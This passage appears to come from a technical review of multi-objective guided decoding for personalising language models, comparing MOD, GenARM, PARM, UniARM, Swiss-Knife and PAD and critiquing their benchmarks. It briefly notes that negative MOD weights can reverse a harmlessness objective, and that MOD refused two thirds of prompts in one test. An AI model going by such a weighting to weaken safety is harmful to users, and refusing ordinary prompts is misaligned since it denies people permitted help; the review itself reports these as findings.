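After opening A, the total reward is always 1, so the correct value is 1.00. After opening B, the total is 2 or 0, so the correct value is $\log\frac{e^2+1}{2}$, or about 1.43. Each scorer gives a reward of 1 to half of the endings after either opening, so its regularised value is $\log\frac{e+1}{2}$, or 0.62, and the two values add up to 1.24 for either opening.

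Since both scorers give the same outputs for A and B, no formula that uses only those outputs can be right about both. The outputs don't show whether the same ending scores well with both scorers. Opening B is better because a steered model can then produce the ending that is both brief and warm. Correct steering multiplies the odds of B against A by about 1.5 at β = 1 and by about 74 at β = 5. Adding the separate values, of either kind, leaves the odds unchanged.

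*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018), a paper on reinforcement learning in general, gives the exact size of the error for two rewards whose weights add up to 1. The correct value is the weighted sum minus a correction $C$. For text, it is

$$V_\beta(s) = \sum_i w_i V_{\beta,i}(s) - C(s), \qquad C(s) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_a e^{-\beta C(s \oplus a)} \prod_i \pi_i(a \mid s)^{w_i}$$

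where $\pi_i$ is the ideal steered model for dimension $i$ alone, and $C$ is zero once the answer is finished. The correction is never negative, and it depends on how much the separately steered models disagree.

With weights of one half in the example, the weighted sum is 0.62 for both openings. After opening A, the model steered for brevity chooses the brief ending 73% of the time, and the model steered for warmth 27% of the time. Subtracting the correction, $-\log(2\sqrt{0.73 \times 0.27})$ or 0.12, gives the correct value of 0.50. After opening B, both models give the endings the same probabilities, so the correction is zero and the weighted sum is correct.

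*Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper on robot control, reports the same pattern. The error disappears when the value functions are identical, and grows as they diverge and as more steps remain. Adding regularised values should therefore work best when preferences are compatible and answers are short.

Calculating the correction exactly would require summing over all possible endings, so in practice a network would have to learn it. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the result to other ways of combining rewards and shows that the correction is the optimal value function of another task. Learning it is therefore a new training problem, and the correction changes with the user's weights.

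An operator can combine expected values for any user without retraining, but they steer the model imperfectly. A regularised value network trained on the combined reward steers it correctly, but only for one set of weights. A possible compromise is to extend Zhou and colleagues' Q♯ from predicting the whole distribution of one reward to predicting the joint distribution of several. One network could then serve any weights, though it would need retraining to add a new reward dimension.

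### Multiplying the predictions of several models

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, do without value functions. Their method, MOD (multi-objective decoding), tunes one copy of a language model for each dimension and multiplies the copies' predictions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(a \mid s)^{w_i}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

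The software picks the token with the highest result.

This product is exact for complete answers. A copy that is optimal for its own reward $r_i$ gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}\, e^{\beta r_i}$. Raising these probabilities to the user's weights and multiplying them gives $\pi_{\text{base}}\, e^{\beta \sum_i w_i r_i}$, which is the optimal distribution for the mixed reward. For single tokens, the same algebra gives $\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta \sum_i w_i V_{\beta,i}(s \oplus a)}$, so MOD amounts to adding regularised values without the correction. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing token by token may lower performance.

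In tests with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, MOD achieved 12.8% more overall reward than Rewarded Soups when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour had equal weights. It scored lower than a model retrained for each weighting when the goal was to balance harmlessness and humour. Both comparisons used scores from reward models rather than human ratings.

A mixture can also be worse than each of its parts, and its performance does not necessarily change in proportion to the weights. Shi and colleagues combined three Tulu 2 models, tuned for coding, safety and general answer quality. On a coding test, the models scored 42%, 26% and 27% alone, but a mixture with nearly equal weights scored 22%. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the mixture scored 45%, more than the coding model alone, and its score on mathematical word problems was 44% instead of 33%.

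MOD's weights only have to add up to 1, so some of them can be negative. A negative weight would suit a user who dislikes humour, but it also lets someone reverse a safety objective. Weights of 5 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness lowered the harmlessness score from −8.3 to −14.9.

MOD needs a tuned copy of the language model for every dimension. Xu and colleagues keep the base model frozen by training an autoregressive reward model $\pi_r^{(i)}$ for each dimension instead. Their method, GenARM, then uses

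$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s) \prod_i \pi_r^{(i)}(a \mid s)^{\beta w_i}$$

GenARM was tested on helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 judged the answers to 500 prompts. Its trade-offs between the two were better than those of Rewarded Soups and about as good as those of reinforcement learning repeated for each weighting. The same 7-billion-parameter reward models could also steer a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca model. In one example, a user asked how to post a tweet that seems to come from the president. With helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, the steered model advised against it and suggested a parody account. A model tuned only for harmlessness discouraged the idea and offered no alternative.

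Xu and colleagues varied the coefficients while keeping the helpfulness coefficient plus 0.2 times the harmlessness coefficient equal to 1. The harmlessness coefficient could therefore be as high as 5, while the helpfulness coefficient could be no more than 1. They presumably found that equal coefficients didn't give the two scorers equal influence.

### One reward model for every weighting

With separate scorers, each extra dimension adds a model that has to run at every token. Lin and colleagues replace them in PARM with a single autoregressive reward model that takes the user's weights as an input. PARM builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of tuning that leaves a model's weight matrices frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, to each one. PARM puts a small matrix between them:

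$$\theta(w) = \theta_0 + B\,W(w)\,A$$

(A constant factor is left out here.) Part of $W$ is the same for all users. A small layer calculates the 16 entries of the other part from the user's weights. All of this happens inside the scorer, and the base model stays frozen.

In each round of training, PARM draws a random set of weights. If it draws 0.7 for brevity and 0.3 for warmth, it minimises 0.7 times the loss on brevity comparisons plus 0.3 times the loss on warmth comparisons. This is the same loss as for a crowd in which 70% of people choose by brevity alone and 30% by warmth alone. One person with mixed tastes, however, may accept a slightly longer answer if it is much warmer. The labels record which answer is warmer but not by how much, so PARM can learn about such trade-offs only indirectly, for example from labels being less consistent when two answers are nearly equal.

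*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) changes both the design and the loss. It turns a written description of each dimension into a vector and averages these vectors by the user's weights. The averaged vector scales and shifts one shared set of features inside the scorer. An additional loss uses existing reward models to score both answers in a pair, and labels the one with the higher weighted total as better. This label depends on how much the scores differ, so it captures trade-offs that PARM's loss can miss.

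Both papers evaluate a method by trying many weightings and plotting the average scores of the resulting answers, with one axis for each dimension. A point is on the Pareto front if no other point is at least as good on every dimension and better on one. Two measures summarise the plot:

- Hypervolume is the size of the region between a fixed, poor reference point and the front. With a reference point of (0, 0), the points (3, 1) and (1, 3) cover an area of 5, and adding (2, 2) increases it to 6.
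- The mean inner product multiplies each score by the user's weight for that dimension, adds the results and averages over all the weightings. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and scores of 3 and 1, the inner product is 2.4.

Hypervolume and the mean inner product don't directly show whether users get the mixture they asked for. Hypervolume doesn't depend on which weights produced which point, so it would stay the same if users' answers were swapped. Lin and colleagues use the mean inner product to measure how well answers match the weights, but it also rises when all the scores rise. A method that ignored the weights and always scored (4, 4) would get a mean inner product of 4, whereas one that scored (3, 1) for a user who cared only about the first dimension and (1, 3) for a user who cared only about the second would get 3.

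The two teams ran nearly the same test of helpfulness and harmlessness, with the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca as the base model and 11 weightings:

| Method | Hypervolume, Lin and colleagues | Mean inner product, Lin and colleagues | Hypervolume, UniARM paper | Mean inner product, UniARM paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.8 | 1.40 | 68.5 | 1.61 |
| MOD | 90.0 | 2.15 | 88.7 | 2.36 |
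| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 97.7 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 109.0 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | not tested | not tested | 129.2 | 3.58 |

The order by hypervolume is the same in both papers. The mean inner product is less stable, since GenARM's score more than doubled from one paper to the other. The UniARM paper limited answers to 512 tokens instead of 1,024, which may explain part of the change.

Lin and colleagues attribute GenARM's lower results to conflicts between independently trained scorers. Another possible cause is that the scorers' outputs are on different scales. Both teams gave GenARM coefficients between 0 and 1 for each dimension, without the larger coefficient for harmlessness that Xu and colleagues had used. A fairer test would first adjust the scales of the separate scorers.

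Without the additional loss, UniARM's hypervolume was 123.5, so most of its lead over PARM came from the new design. The same reward models apparently supplied both the training labels and the test scores, which may have favoured UniARM.

A single scorer saves more time when the scorers are large. With three dimensions, 1.1-billion-parameter scorers and a 7-billion-parameter base model, PARM took 39 seconds to write 512 tokens and GenARM took 48. With 7-billion-parameter scorers and a 13-billion-parameter base model, PARM and UniARM both took 8.7 seconds to write 128 tokens, and GenARM took 18.6.

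But the operator loses some interchangeability with PARM, because adding humour means retraining its scorer for all the dimensions, whereas GenARM needs only one new scorer. *MATO* (2026) criticises guided decoding more generally for needing a trained token-level reward model for each preference, which takes a lot of training when users' preferences change and new ones appear. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) keeps a separate autoregressive reward model for each dimension and treats combining them as a game theory problem.

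### Scorers with different scales

A scorer's influence depends on both its preference weight and how much its scores vary between candidates, because the weight multiplies the score. If brevity scores vary four times as much as warmth scores, equal weights give brevity four times the influence. A user who asks for 70% brevity and 30% warmth then gets about 90% brevity and 10% warmth.

Ordinary training does not put scorers on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry loss produces large reward gaps when people's choices are consistent. Almost anyone can tell which of two answers is shorter, but people often disagree about which is warmer. A brevity scorer will therefore tend to have larger gaps than a warmth scorer, even for a user who cares little about brevity. In an autoregressive reward model, the scale also depends on a constant the developer chose for the training loss.

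Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (September 2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, adjust the scales at every step of writing. A small language model proposes seven continuations, and each scorer $k$ gives continuation $i$ a score $r_{k,i}$. The software subtracts the scorer's average over the seven and divides by its standard deviation:

$$\hat r_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}_k}{\text{sd}_k}$$

It applies the user's weights only after this step. Karmakar and colleagues prove that, without the step, a scorer's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight multiplied by its standard deviation. With it, the influence equals the weight, and multiplying all of a scorer's outputs by ten or adding a constant to them does not change the ranking.

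This adjustment magnifies differences that don't matter. If all seven continuations are about equally warm, dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns small errors in the warmth scorer into large differences. Warmth would still have 30% of the influence on a step that only states a router's model number. An operator could avoid this by dividing instead by each scorer's typical spread, measured once on a large sample of answers.

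The experiments used scorers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Their standard deviations were 0.0035, 0.0008 and 0.0050, so equal weights without the adjustment would give honesty only about 9% of the influence. When Karmakar and colleagues removed the adjustment, the honesty score fell from 0.66 to 0.41 and the quality score from 0.79 to 0.60, while safety barely changed. The theorem predicts this pattern, but they also removed a similar adjustment from the final choice between continuations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of putting the scorers on one scale.

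### Comparing candidates in pairs

Swiss-Knife also selects a continuation through a tournament, rather than taking the one with the highest score as usual. The probability that one continuation beats another depends on the difference between their weighted scores, divided by their combined uncertainty. Half of each comparison also depends on the probabilities the small model assigned to the two continuations. After five rounds of matches, with ratings updated as in chess, the software draws a continuation at random, favouring those with high ratings, high weighted scores and low uncertainty.

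One theorem is meant to show which rating rules are reasonable. It starts from six conditions. The order of the candidates must not matter, and neither adding a constant to every score nor rescaling all the scores and uncertainties may change the ranking. A higher score must help a candidate and hurt its rivals, uncertain scores must count for less, and a rating must be a sum of one-on-one results. Karmakar and colleagues conclude that a rule meets these conditions if and only if it has the form

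$$R_i = \sum_{j \neq i} g\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\text{combined uncertainty of } i \text{ and } j}\right)$$

where $g$ is an increasing function that treats wins and losses symmetrically.

The theorem is wrong in both directions. A rule that divides the difference by the square of the summed uncertainties meets all six conditions but doesn't have this form. And Swiss-Knife's rule breaks the condition on uncertainty when a candidate is far ahead. If the lead is 3 and the combined uncertainty rises from 1 to 2, the rating becomes about 15 times more sensitive to the score, when the condition requires it to become less sensitive. The method can still work, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer Swiss-Knife's rule to others.

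Another theorem shows that a small error in the scores changes Swiss-Knife's selection probabilities by at most a proportionate amount. If the method always chose the highest-scoring candidate, a tiny error could reverse the choice between two that are almost tied. The protection comes from drawing the winner at random, so value augmented sampling, which draws directly from the scores, has it too. When all candidates are equally uncertain, pairwise comparison does not change their ranking, because the sum above puts them in the same order as their scores.

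On 125 prompts about harmlessness, using win probabilities instead of treating every match as certain reduced the average toxicity score from 0.089 to 0.047. But randomly shuffling the uncertainties among candidates worked about as well as using the real ones. Swiss-Knife's uncertainty estimates therefore seem to make match outcomes less certain in general without identifying which scores are unreliable.

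### Results of Swiss-Knife

Karmakar and colleagues compared Swiss-Knife with other methods on 120 prompts, each with seven weightings of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged the answers. The harmonic mean in the last column is low if any one of the three scores is low.

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
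| Unsteered model | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| ARGS | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| MOD | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

MOD did badly because it refused two thirds of the prompts. Swiss-Knife had the highest harmonic mean at all seven weightings, but some of its lead over the unsteered model may come from a difference in the underlying models. Swiss-Knife uses Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to propose text, while the unsteered model is a differently tuned Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

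The user's weights made little difference, which is the more important result for personalisation. The honesty score was 0.649 with all the weight on honesty, but 0.694 with the weight split between helpfulness and harmlessness. Across the seven weightings, quality ranged only from 0.79 to 0.82 and safety from 0.96 to 0.97. The correlation between the requested weights and the scores was 0.21, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few weightings. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the weights only fine-tune the output. Their test shows that three scorers can improve answers together, but it provides little evidence that changing the weights can adapt answers to different people.

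Changing the weights adds no delay, and swapping a scorer takes 0.05 milliseconds. However, generating text with three scorers is slow, at 2.1 tokens per second compared with 24.5 for the unsteered model.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

Even with perfect scorers on a common scale, some preferences don't fit a weighted sum. Suppose that a user wants every answer to score at least 3 out of 10 on both brevity and warmth, and that the base model can give three answers:

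| Answer | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

Only B is acceptable. But for any non-negative weights that add up to 1, either A or C totals at least 5, while B totals 4. B is on the Pareto front because neither A nor C beats it on both dimensions, but it lies inside the straight line from A to C. Weights can make an answer the top choice only if it lies on the outer edge of the front, and Karmakar and colleagues note that adjusting the scales does not change this.

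*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents a method that maximises one reward while keeping the expected values of the others above chosen thresholds. In effect, the weight on a constrained reward such as warmth varies during the answer, much as β does when an operator sets a minimum for the average value. The same method could enforce a fixed safety minimum for all users.

A threshold on an expected value constrains only the average score. A model that gives answer A half the time and answer C half the time averages 5 on both dimensions, which satisfies a minimum of 3, although the user would reject both answers. To avoid this, an operator could train a value network on a reward that is 1 if the finished answer meets both minimums and 0 if it doesn't. The earlier formula for rewards of 0 or 1 would convert the network's output into a regularised value. However, each new minimum would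 need a new network, so the user could no longer change the minimums with a dial.

Other users may not know their weights but want no dimension neglected. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) treats each step as a game in which the steered model maximises its expected value under the least favourable weights, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The method chooses between blocks of text, as Mudgal and colleagues do, and raises whichever dimension has the lowest expected value. Because expected values are averages, it can't guarantee a minimum for each answer.

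One alternative to the weighted sum lets an operator combine regularised values exactly. If a user's reward is $r = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_i w_i e^{\beta r_i}$, then

$$V_\beta(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_i w_i\, e^{\beta V_{\beta,i}(s)}$$

because the exponentials, unlike the regularised values themselves, do add. At high β, this reward is close to the highest of the separate rewards. It would suit someone who is happy with an answer that is either very brief or very warm, but not someone who wants some of both.

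## Tests on preset preferences such as helpfulness and humour

Most papers on guided decoding test personalisation with invented users. Researchers choose a few preference dimensions, invent users who each want some combination of them, and score the answers with public reward models or a large language model. PARM, UniARM and Swiss-Knife were tested this way, as was PAD, which predicts a user's preference weights from a written description.

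### Inventing the users

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) built an early version of the test from three pairs of opposite preferences. The pairs were for answers simple enough for a primary-school pupil or so advanced that only a PhD student could follow them, concise or very informative answers, and friendly or unfriendly answers. Taking one preference from each pair gives eight simulated users. The researchers also selected 50 open-ended prompts and removed any wording that asked for a particular style. Later papers call these prompts P-Soups.

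Two methods answer each prompt for each user, and GPT-4 picks the better answer on each of the user's three preferences. The answer that wins on more preferences wins the comparison. If a user wants simple, friendly and informative answers, for example, an answer that is simpler and friendlier than the other wins even if it is much less informative. The win rate is the share of non-tied comparisons that a method wins.

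A model that treats everyone alike cannot please all eight users, because their preferences come in opposite pairs. But Chen and colleagues dropped the opposites from their main test of PAD. Their simulated users wanted more helpfulness, harmlessness, humour or a combination of these. None wanted less of any quality, even humour, the only one of the three that is much a matter of taste. A model that wrote helpful, harmless and funny answers for everybody would therefore score well without personalising anything.

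### PAD's results

Chen and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already been fine-tuned on example answers. They used P-Soups and the 1,000 validation prompts of HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated answers. Each answer was limited to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Three public reward models scored helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. A fourth, ArmoRM, also scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the unsteered model's.

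The tests compared PAD with nine other methods, including Rewarded Soups and MOD. MORLHF and MODPO train the language model on a weighted mixture of objectives. Personalized Soups and Rewarded Soups average the weights of separately trained models. *Rewards-in-Context* (RiC; Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to produce answers that match reward scores written in its prompt. Aligner and MetaAligner use a second model to rewrite finished answers. The simplest method was preference prompting.

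| Method | Dimensions targeted | Win rate, P-Soups | Average reward, P-Soups | Win rate, HelpSteer2 | Average reward, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | none | | 0.32 | | 0.17 |
| PAD | one at a time | 84% | 1.28 | 80% | 1.19 |
| Preference prompting | one at a time | 78% | 0.30 | 75% | 0.33 |
| MetaAligner | one at a time | 77% | 0.63 | 73% | 0.34 |
| PAD | all three | 78% | 0.85 | 69% | 0.70 |
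| Preference prompting | all three | 76% | 0.18 | 60% | 0.06 |
| MetaAligner | all three | 71% | 0.32 | 72% | 0.22 |
| Personalized Soups | all three | 81% | −0.09 | 68% | 0.09 |
| MOD | all three | 74% | 0.74 | 59% | 0.56 |
| MODPO | all three | 68% | 0.25 | 52% | 0.10 |
| RiC | all three | 62% | 0.58 | 59% | 0.44 |
| Rewarded Soups | all three | 59% | 0.63 | 51% | 0.43 |
| Aligner | general quality | 51% | 0.19 | 51% | 0.18 |
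| MORLHF | all three | 33% | 0.68 | 58% | 0.43 |

(The paper gives MetaAligner's average reward on P-Soups as 0.21 for one dimension at a time, but its three scores average 0.63.)

PAD's main result is an 84% win rate on P-Soups. Preference prompting reached 78% without training or a second model. If GPT-4 judged all 50 prompts, this gap is about three answers per dimension. When both methods targeted all three dimensions, the gap was two percentage points, or about one answer per dimension. Neither gap is conclusive, because a win rate of 80% over 150 comparisons has a standard error of about three points. PAD's nine-point lead on HelpSteer2 with three dimensions is more substantial.

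With all three dimensions, though, PAD had a lower win rate than Personalized Soups on P-Soups and a lower one than MetaAligner on HelpSteer2. Chen and colleagues report that PAD did best on seven of ten measures on each dataset, but they counted its results for one dimension at a time, while most rivals had to satisfy all three at once. PAD's three-dimension version led or tied on four measures on P-Soups and five on HelpSteer2.

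The separate scores show where PAD's gains came from:

| Measure | P-Soups: unsteered | P-Soups: PAD, one dimension | P-Soups: PAD, three | HelpSteer2: unsteered | HelpSteer2: PAD, one dimension | HelpSteer2: PAD, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, public reward model | 1.06 | 1.31 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Helpfulness, ArmoRM | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Helpfulness, GPT-4 win rate | | 74% | 63% | | 62% | 43% |
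| Harmlessness, public reward model | 0.83 | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| Harmlessness, ArmoRM | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-4 win rate | | 92% | 87% | | 87% | 77% |
| Humour, public reward model | −0.93 | 1.50 | 0.75 | −0.56 | 1.57 | 0.94 |
| Humour, GPT-4 win rate | | 88% | 83% | | 92% | 88% |

When PAD targeted one dimension at a time, humour accounted for 84% of the increase in average reward on P-Soups. Combining three dimensions reduced helpfulness. On HelpSteer2, GPT-4 judged the three-dimension version more helpful than the unsteered model in only 43% of comparisons.

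Chen and colleagues also used PAD's scorer to choose among ten complete answers from the base model. This raised harmlessness on P-Soups from 0.83 to 1.09, slightly more than steering each token did. Humour rose only from −0.92 to −0.78, compared with 0.82 when steering each token, presumably because the base model wrote few funny answers for the scorer to choose from. The 0.82 is itself well below the 1.50 that steering each token reached in the main results, and Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference.

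### Preferences missing from the training data

PAD's lead over preference prompting on supposedly unseen qualities comes from a second test on P-Soups. Chen and colleagues made eight simulated users by combining one quality from each of three opposing pairs: "expert" or "preliminary", "informative" or "concise", and "creative" or "factual". For all eight, PAD's win rate over the unsteered model was also higher than MetaAligner's. The paper shows these win rates only in a chart.

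Some of the supposedly new qualities resembled ones in the training data. About 35,000 training examples came from HelpSteer2, whose labels include complexity and verbosity. Verbosity is nearly the opposite of "concise", and complexity is close to "expert". The paper's example of a training prompt also asks for an "expert and comprehensive" answer. "Creative" is the most plausibly new preference, although the training on humour may have helped with it.

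### The scorers and the judge

PAD was trained largely on labels from the three public reward models later used to test it. About 70% of its training examples came from HH-RLHF, and Chen and colleagues labelled these with Yang and colleagues' procedure, which scores answers with public reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They took the reward models for their tests from the same source. A high test score therefore shows that PAD learned what these models reward, which may differ from what people find helpful or funny.

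ArmoRM provides a partial check. When PAD targeted harmlessness on P-Soups, the public reward model's score rose from 0.83 to 1.03, but ArmoRM's fell from 0.97 to 0.93. ArmoRM's helpfulness score also improved. There is no ArmoRM score for humour, where PAD gained most, so the evidence for that gain comes only from GPT-4 and a scorer that probably also labelled PAD's training data.

GPT-4's judgments and the reward models' scores were often inconsistent. Personalized Soups had the second-highest overall win rate on P-Soups when GPT-4 was the judge, but its average reward was lower than the unsteered model's. Preference prompting for all three qualities lowered the humour score from −0.93 to −1.28, yet its answers won 71% of GPT-4's humour comparisons. Chen and colleagues acknowledge such inconsistencies and suspect that the reward models are sometimes unreliable.

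However, GPT-4 may not have judged the requested preference either. The paper's sample judging prompt covers helpfulness, harmlessness, detail and other general qualities, but does not mention what the user wanted. In one example, a user planning a trip to Okinawa asked for a "preliminary, concise, and factual" answer. PAD and preference prompting each produced a list of five suggestions with explanations. GPT-4 rated them equally concise and chose PAD's because it was more detailed. In another example, a user wanted a humorous answer about self-sufficient homes. PAD's answer contained no joke, but GPT-4 chose it for its practical advice.

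General-purpose reward models are also a poor measure of individual taste. Ma and colleagues used four of them, including ArmoRM, to select from a pool of answers written for a particular user. When the researchers instead selected the answer closest in wording to the user's own text, results kept improving as the pool grew. With the best reward model, results stopped improving almost immediately and achieved only a small part of the possible gain. The test measured overlap in wording, but it shows that a reward model can identify generally good answers without identifying which one suits a given person.

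Human judges can also rank methods differently from GPT-4. Jang and colleagues had 24 crowdworkers repeat GPT-4's comparisons. Preference prompting won 51.7% of its comparisons on average when GPT-4 judged and 44.7% when people did. Against a model trained on general preferences, it won 62% with GPT-4 but only 47% with people. GPT-4 ranked Personalized Soups first, while the crowdworkers ranked a version of reinforcement learning with preference prompts first. If GPT-4 favoured prompting in PAD's tests too, human judges might have given PAD a larger lead over prompting. But the crowdworkers judged answers by preferences assigned to simulated users, so their ratings do not show whether people liked answers tailored to their own tastes.

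The 128-token limit also makes the test less realistic. A user who wants a comprehensive answer may get one that is cut off, and the reward models and GPT-4 then judge an incomplete text. Steering errors also have little time to accumulate in short answers.

### Direction, amount and benefit

A win on humour shows at most that the answer became funnier. It does not show that the answer became as funny as the user wanted, or that the user was better off. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, developed a way to measure both the amount of change and its side effects. They describe a text by a list of numbers, one for each attribute, such as reading difficulty or formality. If $z_0$ is the original text, $z^*$ the user's target and $\hat z$ the result, the total error is the distance $\lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$. With $u$ as the unit vector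 pointing from $z_0$ towards $z^*$, it has two parts:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|(z^* - \hat z)\cdot u|}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\lVert (\hat z - z_0) - ((\hat z - z_0)\cdot u)\,u \rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}$$

Miscalibration measures how far the result undershoots or overshoots the request. Side effects are measured as the ratio of the unrequested change to the total change. If a user wants a text to be 0.4 harder to read and just as formal, and the model makes it 0.3 harder and 0.3 more formal, miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and side effects are 0.3/0.42, or 0.71. A judge who compared only reading difficulty before and after would miss the added formality and call this a success.

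Chang and colleagues asked language models to rewrite texts with changes in reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with a median miscalibration of 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.46 for Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects remained large. Even Llama 3.3 70B, which had the smallest side effects of the Llama 3 models, had a median of 0.72. When asked to make a text harder to read, this model also tended to make the text more formal. Changing the wording of the prompts did little to prevent this.

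These tests did not include guided decoding, but one result is relevant to it. Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write four versions of each text and kept the one closest to the target. The median error of the kept versions was 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by the much stronger GPT-4.1. A small model can therefore benefit greatly from a scorer that is given the user's exact preferences, but a scorer fitted to a real person has to estimate them.

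The 8-billion-parameter model was also trained with different rewards, in an experiment that measured only reading difficulty and formality. Rewarding it only for reducing miscalibration increased average side effects from 0.15 to 0.37. Before training, the model had copied the original text in 13% of cases, which avoids side effects by ignoring the request. Scoring only one kind of error can therefore make a method look better than it is.

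PAD's tests provide reasonable evidence that it shifts answers in the requested direction, especially for humour. In another example from Chen and colleagues, PAD wrote an internship offer in several styles, and the humorous version was full of jokes, including one about an endless supply of coffee. The tests provide little evidence about whether PAD can deliver a particular amount of humour, because the simulated users didn't specify how much they wanted. A reward that always increases with humour has no preferred level, so the amount depends on β and on how readily the base model jokes. To request an amount, an operator could use a reward such as $-(h - h^*)^2$, where $h$ is the answer's humour score and $h^*$ is the user's preferred level.

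No real users took part in the tests, so the results don't show whether users would be better served. The simulated users also have the same preferences in every conversation, unlike many real people. In *EXACT*, Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) found someone who preferred a structured list of steps for cooking lasagne but flowing prose for last-minute study tips. A fixed weight for structured answers would be wrong for one of these requests.

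### Later comparisons

Three of PAD's developers later tested *Persona-judge* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a method that needs neither a scorer nor training. It gives two copies of the base model different preference prompts. One copy drafts up to four tokens, and the other checks them. If the first copy assigned probability $q$ to a token and the second assigns it probability $p$, the second accepts it with probability $\min(1, p/q)$ and otherwise draws a replacement. The copies then swap roles. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting tokens follow the checking copy's probabilities, so the method essentially switches between two preference prompts every few tokens.

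On P-Soups, with the same base model as in PAD's main tests, Persona-judge won 84% of comparisons on helpfulness and 98% on harmlessness. PAD's published figures are 74% and 92% when it targets one dimension at a time. Zhang and colleagues omit PAD from their results table but include ARGS, an early method that runs an ordinary reward model on unfinished answers. ARGS scored 74% and 94%, so a much simpler form of guided decoding did about as well as PAD on these two dimensions.

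This comparison is only approximate, because Persona-judge's GPT-4 prompt names the quality to be judged, while PAD's sample prompt covers general quality. Yet most of the rivals' win rates are identical in the two papers, so Zhang and colleagues may have reused the earlier results. The reward models scored PAD above Persona-judge on three of four measures. When Persona-judge targeted nine qualities at once with this base model, it won an average of 72% of comparisons with ordinary prompting, but only 40% on correctness.

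Another comparison favours prompting. The 2025 paper *Well Begun is Half Done* compared several methods on general helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. ARGS and CARDS (which accepts or rejects text in segments) generally did worse than URIAL, which uses in-context learning. Because the comparison used shared standards, it provides little evidence about individual tastes.

Yu and colleagues ran a more relevant comparison, using real people's choices between answers. Their method, EXACT, selects up to three descriptions, such as "concise" or "formal", that best explain each of a person's past choices. For a new request, it finds the most similar past request and adds the descriptions selected for that one to the prompt. They compared it with Drift, which combines scores for many attributes to steer each token. On conversations from PRISM, EXACT predicted people's choices with 66% to 67% accuracy,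 depending on the base model, and Drift with 56% to 61%.

On summaries of Reddit posts, Drift did worse than putting the person's past choices in the prompt for one of three base models. Gemma 2 predicted 63.6% of choices correctly with that prompt and 58.2% with Drift. In a separate test of written answers, judged by Gemini 3 Flash, Drift, which steers tokens, beat the unpersonalised model in 66% to 69% of comparisons. EXACT, which chooses a few words for the prompt, beat it in 72% to 78%. Yu and colleagues did not test PAD, and each run covered only ten people.

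## Tests on real people's preferences, and comparison with prompting

Public collections of human feedback usually record which answer someone chose without linking it to that person's other choices. To test whether a scorer matches an individual's preferences, researchers need enough choices from that person to fit the scorer on some and test it on the rest.

### Records of individual choices

The main source of such records is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Its 1,500 participants were English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including census-representative samples for Britain and the United States. They described their background and how they wanted language models to behave, then held 8,011 conversations with various models and scored the replies. On average, each person sent 18 messages and scored 46 replies. Ranking the replies to each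 message gives about 27 independent comparisons per person, far fewer than the thousands that a separate reward model would need.

Kirk and colleagues sought out controversial and value-laden subjects, on which people disagree most. A high score may therefore mean that the participant agreed with an opinion, not that they liked the style.

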